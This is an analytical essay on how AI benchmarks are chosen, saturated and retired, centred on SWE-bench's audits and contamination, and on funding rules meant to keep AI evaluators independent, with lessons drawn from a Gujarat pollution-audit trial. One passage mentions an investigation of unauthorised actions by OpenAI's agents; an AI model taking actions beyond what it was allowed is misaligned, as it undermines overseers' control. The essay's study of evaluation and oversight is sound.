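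By 2020 the median coefficient was 0.60. For comparison, the World Bank's figure for income in South Africa, the most unequal country in its data, was 0.63. After adjusting for the size and age of each field, Koch and colleagues estimated that the coefficient had risen by 0.113 in five years, though by less in language research. A few elite institutions had produced the dominant datasets.

Researchers had good reasons to concentrate on a few benchmarks. A shared dataset let a small team compete without paying to build its own, and a single agreed score made it easy to see who had done better. Reviewers also came to expect results on familiar datasets, so a researcher with a better but unknown test had trouble publishing.

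### Why developers stay with a familiar test

AI developers face a similar problem. Suppose each has five rivals. Reporting a score on test A is worth 6 to a developer, and reporting one on test B, a better test, is worth 8. Each rival that reports a score on the same test adds 1 to that value, because customers can then compare the two models.

If all six developers report A, each gets 6 + 5 = 11. If all six switched to B, each would get 8 + 5 = 13, but a developer that switches alone drops to 8 because nobody else has a score on B.

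The developers do not all have to switch at once. When two are on B, each of the others gets 8 + 2 = 10 by joining them and 6 + 3 = 9 by staying on A. The first two get 9 each while they wait, 2 less than before, and 13 once everyone has switched. A company about to launch a product may not accept even a temporary loss.

Developers can switch benchmarks gradually because they can report the old and new tests in the same announcement. An old standard therefore usually fades over several releases. Annual exams make the switch easier. AIME 2025 was the obvious successor to AIME 2024, so developers could adopt it without negotiating.

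A benchmark can take years to lose its place, as MMLU, which dates from 2020, shows. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) lists 11 commercial releases between April 2025 and March 2026, and at least eight still used MMLU or MMLU-Pro, even though several leading models had already passed 90% on MMLU. The leaders dropped it only later, and *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) found no MMLU score for GPT-5.6 or Claude Opus 5.

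Leading developers hurt those further behind when they stopped reporting scores on MMLU and MATH-500. Indian models had their strongest results on those two tests, so their developers could no longer show how close they had come to the leaders. A missing score does not prove that a test is saturated, since a developer may also leave it out to save money or avoid an unflattering comparison.

### Who can move the group

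A leading developer can break the deadlock if its rivals particularly want to be compared with it. In the example, suppose matching the leader's test is worth 3 to each rival instead of 1. When the leader moves to B, a rival that stays on A gets 6 + 4 = 10, and one that follows gets 8 + 3 = 11. Each rival now gains by following, whatever the others do.

The same influence can move the group to a worse test. Suppose B is worth 8 to the leader, because its model does well on it, but only 5 to each rival, and matching the leader is worth 6. A rival gets 10 by staying on A and 5 + 6 = 11 by following the leader to B, so it moves. When everyone has moved, the leader has gained 2 and each rival has lost 1. A leading developer that also funds benchmarks could therefore help make its own test the standard without paying or persuading anyone to adopt it.

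An index, which combines several tests into one score, is another way to solve this problem. The company behind the index runs every major model on the chosen tests, so a developer that reports B does not have to wait for its rivals to report it too. In the example, the developer's score on B is worth 13 from the first day.

The best-known index comes from Artificial Analysis. Version 5.0, in use in October 2026, has nine tests. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, four of them count for 15% each: AA-Briefcase (office work), FrontierCode 2.0 (changes to open-source software), Terminal-Bench-Science, and AA-Omniscience (factual recall, with a penalty for wrong guesses). Three more count for 10% each and two for 5% each. Tests that the company marks as private make up 60% of the index.

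Developers can see from these weights where a better score will be noticed. HLE-Diamond, a 1,000-question version of Humanity's Last Exam, has a weight of 10%, so a model that improves by ten points on it gains one point on the index. The same improvement on GPQA Diamond adds nothing, because Artificial Analysis now lists that test as "legacy". It also lists AIME 2025, LiveCodeBench and MMLU-Pro as legacy, so by the following autumn the index no longer included any of the four most popular benchmarks of 2025.

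It is unclear how much the index drives these changes. Artificial Analysis may drop tests that no longer separate the leading models at about the time developers lose interest in them anyway. Its choices still matter commercially, since it sells private benchmarking to some of the companies it ranks. AA-Briefcase and AA-Omniscience, which appear to be its own tests, account for 30% of the index.

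Large customers could have a similar effect. In the example, if a government department offered a contract worth 4 to developers that report B, a developer that switched alone would get 8 + 4 = 12, more than the 11 it gets on A. However, large organisations often prefer to test models privately on their own work. These tests may be very good, but they cannot become public standards while they stay private.

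Researchers who check benchmarks often choose the ones that developers report. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) examined the headline tables in five release reports, from Anthropic, OpenAI and three Chinese developers, and kept the benchmarks that appeared in at least two. This is a sensible way to find the most important benchmarks, but it means that popular ones get more scrutiny, and flaws in an obscure benchmark may go unnoticed until a developer popularizes it.

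### The rise of SWE-bench

SWE-bench came out in 2023 as an academic project, and in under three years it became an industry standard and then went into decline. Each task comes from a real problem that programmers had reported and fixed in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets a description of the problem and the project's code, and has to make changes that pass tests it cannot see. The tests check that the problem is fixed and that nothing else has broken.

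By August 2024 the best systems solved 20% of the tasks. OpenAI wanted to use the benchmark to track how well its models could work on their own, an ability its safety policy treats as a possible danger. OpenAI found that some tasks were almost impossible. One required the code to display a warning whose exact wording was not in the task description.

According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), the company dealt with this by having 93 software developers check 1,699 tasks, with three people reviewing each. OpenAI discarded any task in which at least one reviewer found a serious flaw, which removed 68.3% of them. OpenAI and the original creators released 500 of the remaining tasks as SWE-bench Verified on 13 August 2024. Baack and colleagues wrongly treat it as a 2025 benchmark.

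The same GPT-4o model scored 16% on the old version and 33.2% on the new one. The remaining tasks were somewhat easier on average, but scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, as one would expect if OpenAI had mainly removed impossible ones.

OpenAI paid for quality control on an outside benchmark, SWE-bench, and made the new version, SWE-bench Verified, easy for rivals to adopt. Anyone could download the tasks, so OpenAI didn't have the kind of exclusive access it had with FrontierMath. SWE-bench's creators supported the new version and helped develop a more reliable harness for it. OpenAI also announced that Verified "supersedes" the original, which made it clear to other developers which version to use. OpenAI's remaining influence came from setting the rules for which tasks stayed in the benchmark.

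Developers then adopted Verified as a standard but ran it in different ways. Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489 of the 500 tasks and gave the model a planning tool. For Claude 4, it used all 500 tasks and removed the tool. It averaged five runs for Claude Opus 4.5, 25 for Opus 4.6 and five again for Opus 4.7. From o3-mini onwards, OpenAI used only 477 tasks. Google appears to have used the full set and averaged ten runs for Gemini 3.

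The missing tasks alone could change a ranking. A model that solves 400 of OpenAI's 477 tasks scores 83.9%. On the full set of 500, it would score anywhere from 80.0% to 84.6%, depending on how many of the other 23 tasks it solved. Competing developers sometimes advertised leads smaller than that 4.6-point range.

Readers can seldom correct for such differences, because 96.5% of the published results that Reuel and colleagues collected omitted at least one basic test setting. Developers in the coordination example benefit from reporting results on the same test because customers can compare their scores. But they can get much of the publicity value of a shared benchmark name even if their tests differ slightly.

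### Why OpenAI abandoned it

In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and urged other developers to do the same. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) begins by reporting that the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the remaining tasks explained the slowdown.

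OpenAI examined 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently over 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. The most common flaw was a test that accepted only one way of writing the solution, for example by requiring a function name that the description never mentioned. Other tests checked for features that the description had left out.

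That percentage covers only tasks chosen because a model had trouble with them, so it overstates the error rate of the whole benchmark. But it means that about 82 of the 500 tasks, or 16%, were faulty. A model that solved all the sound tasks and none of the faulty ones would score about 84%, and the leading models were already close to that limit.

OpenAI's other reason was contamination. It used GPT-5 to prompt three models, for up to 15 turns per task, to test what they had memorized. GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce details of some tasks or their original solutions. Claude reproduced a programmer's comment word for word. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible without outside knowledge.

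This is strong evidence that the models had seen some of the material. OpenAI did not estimate how many points each model gained from this exposure, so readers cannot use the finding to correct the rankings. The company had predicted the problem when it released Verified in 2024, because the tasks came from public websites that developers use for training.

The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* points to a possible strategic motive. Contamination can make rival models, especially open-weight ones, look better than they are, so a leading developer may benefit from discrediting the benchmark. But OpenAI's evidence also counted against its own model, and the company published examples that outsiders could examine. OpenAI could have had a commercial reason to abandon the benchmark and still have been right about its flaws.

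### A short-lived replacement

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro, a harder test from Scale AI. Its public part has 731 tasks in four programming languages. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) soon switched from SWE-bench Verified to Pro on its public dashboard. CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* cites the developers' move and the high scores on older tests as reasons. Anthropic, however, still reported a Verified score for Claude Opus 4.7.

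OpenAI withdrew its recommendation later in 2026. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the public tasks in SWE-bench Pro are broken. An automated filter had marked 286 tasks as suspicious. A review by AI agents and a researcher confirmed faults in 200 of them, and a separate review with five engineers per task found faults in 249.

| Version | Who made it | Early score | Later score | Tasks OpenAI found faulty |
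|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench (2023) | Original research team | Not given | 20% by August 2024 | 68% of the 1,699 it checked |
| SWE-bench Verified (2024) | OpenAI and the original team | 33.2% | 80.9% by February 2026 | At least 16% of 500 |
| SWE-bench Pro, public part | Scale AI | 23.3% | 80.3% eight months later | About 30% of 731 |

The faults in SWE-bench Pro did not always lower scores. If 30% of the tasks were broken, a model that scored 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some had tests so weak that an incomplete solution could pass. Others had overly strict tests that a model might satisfy by luck or from memory.

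By then, OpenAI had cleaned up one standard, retired it, recommended a successor and rejected that too. It published more evidence for each decision than most developers publish about the tests they use. But no independent body made any of these decisions, and OpenAI's own models competed on all three versions. By October 2026, Artificial Analysis's index included neither Verified nor Pro and measured coding with FrontierCode 2.0 and Terminal-Bench 4.0.

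### A simulated market for benchmarks

Dave and colleagues built their simulation to explore questions like what would have happened if SWE-bench's tasks had been secret from the start, which nobody can answer by replaying history. It has six developers, one evaluator, 51 groups of customers, a regulator, four types of funder and a news outlet. Each run has 40 rounds, each representing a month.

In every round, developers divide their budgets between research, safety and product work. The evaluator publishes scores, the news outlet covers them, customers may change supplier, and funders decide whom to support. Dave and colleagues ran each version of the market 50 times with fixed rules for these decisions. They ran it another ten times with an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, making the decisions for the developers, the regulator and the funders.

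Each simulated AI model has six abilities: reasoning, coding, knowledge, safety, communication and acting as an agent. A benchmark gives each ability a weight, and a model's score is the weighted total plus random noise. Customers also weight the abilities, and their weights determine how satisfied they are. The researchers compared each benchmark's scores with the satisfaction of the customers whose needs it matched best.

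When hidden tests replaced public ones, the gap between scores and satisfaction narrowed on ten of the 13 benchmarks. It widened on the other three, which covered instruction following, clinical reasoning and legal reasoning. With fixed rules, the gap narrowed on nine.

The gap could widen because the hidden questions measured a slightly different mix of abilities from the public ones. The effect on a score is:

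change in score = sum of ability × (hidden weight − public weight)

A model with an ability of 0.5 in medical knowledge and 0.8 in reasoning would score 0.605 on a public clinical test that gives knowledge a weight of 0.65 and reasoning 0.35. If the hidden version weights them equally, the score rises to 0.65. The higher score suggests that the model is more useful to doctors, even though the model hasn't changed. In the simulation, developers had invested heavily in reasoning because many benchmarks rewarded it, so a shift in weight toward reasoning raised all their scores.

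Hiding the questions did not by itself produce this pattern. When Dave and colleagues kept the weights identical and changed only the scores, each benchmark's gap widened in 40% to 70% of runs, about as often as expected by chance.

The result is a hypothesis because the researchers chose the numbers that produce it, including the benchmarks' weights, the customers' needs, and the direction in which each hidden test differed from its public version. When they added a specialist knowledge test to the opening set, the gaps for clinical and legal reasoning never widened in the runs with fixed rules. When they counted only customers who cared mainly about safety, four of the 13 benchmarks changed sides. The agreement between the AI-driven and rule-driven runs is also weaker support than it seems, because both used the same scoring system.

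A smaller experiment by Dave and colleagues addresses paid testing more directly by letting the evaluator charge developers for extra submissions and early information about new benchmarks. In two AI-driven runs, scores drifted slightly further from customer satisfaction. The market became less concentrated in those runs but more concentrated in 30 runs with fixed rules, and two runs are too few to settle which result is more plausible. The researchers also outlined, but have not run, a study of developers that sponsor a benchmark and learn its contents before their rivals, with FrontierMath as the real example.

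### Hidden tests and saturation in practice

Some real data bear on whether secrecy keeps a benchmark useful. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, studied 60 text benchmarks and compared the scores of the five best models on each. They defined saturation as:

saturation = exp(−R²), where R = (best score − fifth-best score) / expected noise

The result is near 1 when the top five are too close to tell apart and near 0 when they are far apart. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had a value of at least 0.7, which counts as high or very high saturation.

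That count depends heavily on how the researchers estimated noise. To stop huge datasets from dominating the results, they treated a test as if it had only the square root of its real number of questions. Suppose the best model scores 90% on a 400-question test and the fifth-best scores 85%. With the adjustment, the test counts as having 20 questions, the expected noise is about 10 points, and saturation is high, at 0.79. With all 400 questions, the noise is about 2 points and saturation is almost zero, at 0.01.

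When Akhtar and colleagues removed the adjustment, the benchmarks stayed in nearly the same order, but only 18% kept the same category. Their comparisons between types of benchmark are therefore more reliable than the figure of 29.

The study found that hidden tests were no less saturated than public ones, but only four of the 60 tests were hidden, so it could easily have missed a benefit from hiding them. Hiding a test also guards against contamination, though the test will still saturate if models really learn to do the tasks.

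Older tests tended to be more saturated, and larger ones less so. Expert-written benchmarks also seemed to last longer than others of similar age. Once the researchers accounted for age, a benchmark's popularity in developers' reports made no clear difference to saturation. However, most benchmarks in the sample were already widely used, so the comparison provides little evidence about obscure ones.

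Secrecy also makes it harder for a test to become a shared standard, because outsiders cannot judge what it measures. *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?* (Truong, Wang and colleagues) proposes, as a compromise, hiding the questions but publishing the design, including what the test is meant to measure and the evidence that it does so. The SAT, an American university admissions exam, already works roughly like this.

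Publishing a test's design could also reduce the mismatch in the simulation, if the builders showed that their hidden questions covered the same abilities in the same proportions as the public examples. However, Truong and colleagues describe one economic model that favours keeping the weights hidden, because developers who do not know how much each part of a test will count have a reason to spread their effort across all of them. A builder could satisfy both concerns by publishing the list of abilities at the start and the exact weights after the test.

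### How saturation creates demand for new tests

Developers replace benchmarks quickly. Of the benchmarks they named in 2025, 71.9% were no more than three years old, and 28.1% came out that year. Newer benchmarks increasingly dealt with agents, while a falling share of announcements included benchmarks for mathematics, programming and general knowledge as the year went on.

The replacements are also likely to cost more. SWE-bench's creators saved money by collecting tasks from public code, but this led to many of the faults OpenAI later found, because programmers had written the original tests to check one particular fix. After its second audit, OpenAI called for new benchmarks that experienced software developers build specifically for testing models. Esposito and Zhang argue that harder questions also need scarcer experts.

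A shorter useful life also raises a benchmark's cost per month of use. Suppose a benchmark costs $1 million to build. If it stays useful for 18 months, roughly the time between when OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified and when it decided to abandon it, the cost is about $56,000 a month. If it stays useful for eight months, the time in which scores on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3%, the cost is $125,000 a month.

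When models solve benchmarks quickly, funders that can act fast have an advantage. A developer can see before anyone else that a test is nearly solved, because it runs the test on its unreleased models. It can commission a harder one immediately and have a result ready for its next launch. If a public or philanthropic funder spends six months choosing a team and another six building the test, the leading models could nearly solve it soon after it appears.

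## Funding rules meant to keep evaluators independent

A developer that pays for outside testing usually chooses the evaluator, negotiates the fee and decides whether to hire it again. The developer may also control access to the model and influence what the evaluator publishes. Six kinds of rules, some in use and others only proposed, limit different parts of this influence.

| Rule | What the developer can no longer do | What it can still do |
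|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Hide its payments and other ties | Use all of them openly |
| Refusal of developers' cash | Threaten to stop paying | Withdraw credits or early access |
| Right to publish | Suppress a bad result | Choose the evaluator and not hire it again |
| Common fund | Cut off one evaluator by itself | Influence the fund along with other developers |
| Outside assignment | Pick a lenient evaluator | Refuse access to unreleased models |
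| Public funding | Influence the test through money | Lobby the government and refuse access |

### Disclosure and its gaps

The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of twelve organisations, has written AEF-1, a detailed disclosure standard for AI evaluation dating from December 2025. Transluce, a nonprofit that studies how AI models behave, founded and chairs the Forum, according to its own *Governance* page. The standard includes a checklist for evaluators. They must disclose conflicts of interest, and the developer they are evaluating must not control them organisationally or financially.

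Suppose a developer pays a law faculty $300,000 to write and run a benchmark in tax law. With full disclosure, readers would know about the fee, any API credits, and which problems the developer had seen. They could then be suspicious of the developer's score, but they would not know how many points to subtract.

AEF-1 also misses some ties, as the researcher Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*. The checklist question covers anyone on the evaluation who works for the developer or a direct competitor at the same time, but not someone whose job there ended last month or who has an offer for next month. The journal PNAS, by comparison, counts competing interests from the previous 48 months. When METR assessed Anthropic in November 2026, one evaluator was in talks with Anthropic about a job, and the answer on the checklist was still "No". METR seems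 to have disclosed the talks itself, which the checklist did not require.

Another gap in AEF-1 is that it requires an evaluator to disclose shares held by a rival of the developer being assessed, but does not expressly forbid that rival from controlling the evaluator. OpenAI named the AI company Goodfire as one of its assessors in November 2026, and Anthropic had invested in Goodfire in April 2025. Bak-Coleman found no public information on whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. Such ties matter particularly for benchmarks, because a developer can move up a ranking if its rival's score falls. Two American heart associations have a stricter rule for the panels that write their guidelines. A panel member with ties to a competing company may join the discussion but cannot vote on the recommendations those ties affect.

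Even full disclosure does not remove the conflict of interest. If Epoch AI had named OpenAI as the funder when it launched FrontierMath, the mathematicians could have decided whether to take part, but OpenAI would still have had most of the solutions.

### Refusing developers' money

An evaluator that takes no money from developers, such as METR, can publish a bad score without losing income. To do the same, the law faculty in the example would have to get its $300,000 from another source, probably a foundation or its own university.

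An evaluator that takes no money from a developer might still depend on it for access. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR is not, partly because Anthropic can revoke any authority it gives METR. This objection applies mainly to unreleased models and internal records, since anyone can buy access to a released model.

Many advocates of independent evaluation would accept some payment from developers. In September 2026 more than 100 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), a letter about outside evaluators who work inside a developer with access similar to an employee's. Under the letter's conditions, a developer may pay the evaluator a flat fee, but no payment may depend on what the evaluator finds. The developer should not own or govern the evaluator or have other significant business with it. The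 letter also calls for funding arrangements that leave evaluators confident they will still have money after an unflattering report.

The rule on other business responds to a familiar problem in accounting. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) gives the example of Arthur Andersen, which ignored signs of fraud at the energy company Enron while auditing its accounts and earning millions from it in consulting fees. Vals AI and Artificial Analysis, whose heads signed the letter in a personal capacity, both sell services to the AI industry, so a strict reading of the rule could disqualify them from embedded work at their own customers.

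### Dependence on a few philanthropists

Evaluators that refuse developers' money mostly turn to philanthropy, but critics argue that much of this money also comes from people with ties to AI companies. In an earlier post, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), Bak-Coleman traced the links around the AI Evaluator Forum and found that some billionaires who invest in AI companies also fund the charities that support evaluators. Staff also move between the companies, the charities and the evaluators. The head of Guidelight, an organisation in the network, had advised OpenAI on policy and then run a philanthropic funder's AI programme. Many of the charities belong to effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct donations where they will do the most good and takes the risk of an AI catastrophe seriously.

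Bak-Coleman asks how people would react if shareholders in BP and Shell funded charities that paid the evaluators of oil companies. He thinks a charity in the middle does not remove the funders' influence, and that oversight is legitimate only if the public believes the evaluator is independent. There is some reason to doubt that the public believes this. Olson (2026) writes in *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely* that few people trust the industry or the safety advocates who came from inside it.

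METR examines potential conflicts of interest case by case. Under its policy, staff write down the details of any potential conflict and what the person involved contributed to the assessment, then ask whether a reasonable outsider who read this would have "materially less trust in the assessment". METR has also disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Bak-Coleman expects evaluators' defenders to say that some donors have moved their shares into charitable vehicles and that former employees have sold theirs. He replies that he is criticising the structure of the funding, not anyone's intentions.

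The defence about shares is only partly convincing. A donor who gives shares in an AI company to a charity gives up the personal profit, but the charity will have more to spend if the company does well. However, Bak-Coleman does not identify any finding that a donor changed. The direction in which philanthropic money would push results is also unclear. A donor with shares in a developer may want flattering results, while one who fears a catastrophe may prefer tests that produce alarming results.

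Philanthropists are more likely to influence what benchmarks test than the scores. Coefficient Giving has supplied nearly all of Epoch AI's itemised donations, so a change in the funder's priorities could reshape Epoch AI's work even if the funder never asked for a particular result. Evaluators could reduce this risk by finding more funders with different interests, though few foundations spend heavily on AI testing.

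### The right to publish

An evaluator can take a developer's money and still protect its results if the contract lets it publish whatever it finds. Epoch AI had the right to do so when Google paid it to test Gemini 2.5 Deep Think. With the same right, the law faculty in the example could publish a low score on its tax problems without the developer's permission.

Embedded evaluation led to a dispute over control of publication in the autumn of 2026. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI promised them "editorial independence" a few days later. But on 13 October Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews, a fight over what gets made public* (2026), citing two unnamed people familiar with the talks, reported that both companies had sought significant control over publication.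 Stan's *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (2026) reported that both were still asking for strict control on 5 October, after their public promises. Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had apparently moved on by 8 October.

The companies feared that embedded evaluators would take trade secrets to rivals. The concern is reasonable, since such evaluators can see how a developer trains its models. The negotiators discussed having the developer's employees watch the evaluators at work and barring evaluators from working at two developers at once. However, another of Reuters' sources pointed out that the secrets a developer most wants to protect may include what outsiders need to know about a model's risks.

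Anthropic replied that evaluators it had worked with before choose their own methods and decide what to publish. It keeps the right to review and approve reports from new firms while they learn how its models work. This seems to conflict with Amodei's promise, and it gives Anthropic the most control over the evaluators with the least experience of resisting a client. OpenAI said it does not seek to approve whole reports. It removes confidential details, and evaluators may tell readers when it has made large cuts.

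Two days after the Reuters report, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had begun receiving employee-like access. METR will publish its risk assessments, and Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto a report. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and weaker publication rights. In November, OpenAI announced its own agreements with METR, Transluce, Apollo Research and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). The four organizations publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. In its letter, the AI Evaluator Forum also accepts redactions if they are time-limited and protect only interests such as intellectual property, privacy and public safety.

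A developer without a veto can still influence a report by commenting on it. In August 2026 METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, published an investigation of unauthorised actions by OpenAI's agents. According to Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026), the investigators changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone after hearing from OpenAI. The investigators said that, apart from exclusions the report identified, they had left out nothing relevant to their conclusions. Such comments can correct mistakes, but readers cannot easily tell which changes were corrections and which were concessions to the developer.

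Publication terms should be easier to agree on for benchmarks than for embedded work. A score of 72% on tax problems reveals almost nothing about how a developer built its model, so there is little reason to redact it. Delay could matter more than redaction, because if a developer can hold back a poor score for a month after launch, many customers will have chosen a model before they see it.

Even when evaluators have the right to publish, the developer still chooses the evaluator. A company that dislikes a report can hire someone else next time, and evaluators know this when they write the report.

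### A common fund paid by developers

With a common fund, developers would not pay their evaluators directly. Koivula and Tlaie propose that leading AI companies contribute 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million per company at 2025 spending levels. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society. The fund would select and pay evaluators, set minimum qualifications for them, and move them to a different developer after a set period. Evaluators could use a protected channel to report attempts to interfere with their work.

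For a benchmark, the fund could pay the law faculty its $300,000, keep the problems secret from every contributor, and pay a separate team to run all the leading models on them. It could also support the upkeep of older tests, which a single developer has little reason to pay for once its launch is over.

On 18 September 2026, Anthropic announced that its first embedded evaluators would come from Faculty, the AI business of the consulting firm Accenture. According to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026), Anthropic will pay for the work directly, although it says the money should come from pooled or government sources, because it says neither source exists yet. The two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026).

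Accenture was already the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and it helps other businesses adopt AI, so it may lose business if its evaluation discourages customers from using Claude. The arrangement also appears to conflict with the AI Evaluator Forum's rule, published the same day, against evaluators having other significant business with the developer they evaluate. However, Accenture could survive the loss of one client more easily than a small nonprofit could, so Anthropic's fees alone may give it less reason to be lenient.

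Anthropic's planned investment averages at least $200 million a year, four times the largest contribution Koivula and Tlaie had in mind. Cost is therefore unlikely to prevent a common fund. Getting every developer to join is harder, because a company that stays out can still use the benchmarks its rivals pay for. Meta might stay out. Gold (2026), in *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*, reports that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had discussed a standards body, and that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg had reportedly advised President Trump against it.

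Contributions tied to spending would also be unequal. If five developers paid $50 million, $40 million, $30 million, $20 million and $10 million, the largest would supply a third of the budget. It could influence the fund by threatening to leave, unless the law made payment compulsory. A fund also wouldn't remove interests that all the developers share, so if they advise it, it may still neglect subjects such as energy use and the treatment of data workers.

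### Assigned auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence that such rules can work comes from industrial pollution audits in India. From 1996 the state of Gujarat required its more polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit, and each plant hired and paid its own auditor. Safeguards added by the High Court barred an audit firm from serving the same plant for more than three years in a row and let the regulator withdraw the licence of any auditor it caught cheating.

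These safeguards did not produce honest reports. Some plants could buy an audit for $200 to $300, less than it cost to take the measurements, so some auditors probably made up at least part of their figures. The regulator considered the reports useless for enforcement and gave them little more than a formal review.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system over two years with the state's pollution regulator. They took all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions and randomly assigned half to the new rules, which had four parts:

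- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee, high enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
- A separate technical agency repeated a random 20% of the readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched the repeat checks.

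The other plants kept hiring their own auditors. Near the end of the trial, the same technical agencies also made unannounced checks on a sample of these plants, so the researchers could measure false reporting in both groups.

Under the old system, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit, many of them just below it. Under the new rules, that share was 80% lower, at about 6%. Average pollution from the plants also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because the dirtiest plants cut their emissions.

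Some auditors worked under both systems at once, and they reported more truthfully when the pool paid them. This is strong evidence that the payment and checking rules caused the change, since the same auditors' honesty and skill were present in both groups. It also supports Bak-Coleman's view that a system's structure matters more than the character of the people in it.

Duflo and colleagues introduced all four parts of the new rules together, so the trial cannot show which part had the most effect or prove that a common fund works by itself. They have weaker evidence, from outside the randomised comparison, that accuracy pay in the second year improved reporting further. Koivula and Tlaie recommend rotation, but under the old system a three-year limit did not stop plants from finding lenient auditors.

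### What would carry over to benchmarks

Repeat checks would be the easiest part to copy. An organiser could have a second evaluator rerun a random fifth of all benchmark scores, without telling the first evaluator which ones. If the first evaluator had inflated five scores, the chance of rerunning at least one of them would be 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. For ten inflated scores, it would be 89%. If a benchmark costs $75,000 to run on ten models, rerunning it on two of them would add about $15,000.

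The reruns would have to use the same harness and settings, just as the technical agency in Gujarat measured the same pollutants at the same places. Evaluators would therefore need to document their tests far better than most do now and run each model several times. If scores vary from run to run with a standard deviation of two points, two single runs can differ by five points even when both are reported honestly. If each score is the average of five runs, a gap of more than about 2.5 points would be suspicious.

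A flat fee from a pool would also work well for running a finished benchmark, because the organiser can estimate the cost of tokens in advance. How well random assignment works depends on the type of test. Many university groups could run a set of programming tasks, but very few organisations can test whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. If only two are qualified, a random draw will often give a developer the evaluator it would have chosen anyway.

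It is harder to pay test designers for accuracy. A second visitor can measure a chimney's emissions, but no similar measurement can show how many questions in a professional exam should concern tax, or how heavily a coding test should weigh security. A fund could pay the law faculty for clear questions and correct answers, but people would still have to judge whether it had written the right test.

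Outright false reporting also seems much rarer for AI benchmarks than it was for pollution in Gujarat. Epoch AI found no systematic exaggeration when it compared developers' published GPQA scores with its own. Developers gain more from choosing which models to test, which settings to use and which results to announce. Assigning evaluators and rechecking their work would do little about these choices unless the organiser also published every result, including results for versions the developer later abandoned.

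The plants in Gujarat had to take part because the state could close any plant that failed to submit an audit. An AI fund could assign an evaluator to a released model without asking its developer, but for an unreleased model it would need either the developer's consent or a law requiring the developer to take part.

### Public funding

Governments can pay evaluators with tax money, so that developers have no part in the payment. Several governments already run testing bodies, and their international network, NAAIMES, has ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. A public agency could commission the tax-law problems, keep them secret, assign universities to run them and publish every major model's scores.

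Public money brings other pressures. A government that wants its own AI companies to succeed may not welcome a benchmark on which foreign models do better. Its priorities can also change, so a benchmark that needs new questions every year could lose its funding after an election. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which began in November 2024, has since dropped "safety" from its name and moved its focus to the science of measurement.

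Developers can also keep some influence over government testing. NIST's programme of secret tests relies on companies to volunteer their models, and OpenAI and other companies have contributed to a British government grant programme.

Under a compulsory levy, every large developer would pay a fixed share of its spending, a public body would choose the evaluators, and no company could withdraw because of a bad score. This would come closest to the system in Gujarat, but it would need legislation, and evaluators could still face political pressure.

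### Tests without consequences

Some critics doubt that better funding would change much while developers remain free to ignore the results. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that such work "may not amount to much" if its findings have little influence on decisions about AI development. Apollo Research is one of OpenAI's assessors, so it has no obvious interest in playing down the work's value. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, says its members carry out outside assessments "where appropriate".

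Regulators have reason to be cautious about attaching penalties to test results. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, considers the science too young for an independent evaluation to certify that a model is safe. Open Philanthropy also worried that evaluation was not mature enough for the role governments expected it to play. If a law barred every model that scored below 80% on a safety benchmark, developers would train for that benchmark, and a flawed question could keep a safe product off the market.

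The pollution trial suggests that reliable tests and enforcement depend on each other. Gujarat's regulator already had the power to close plants, but it made little use of audits it did not trust. When the reports became more accurate, the plants with the most to fear from the regulator cleaned up the most. Accurate reports might have achieved much less without penalties.

Capability benchmarks can influence developers even without a law, because customers and journalists pay attention to them. Safety benchmarks get much less of this attention, and leading developers left them out of their 2025 release announcements. The objection is therefore strongest for the tests that matter most to the public.

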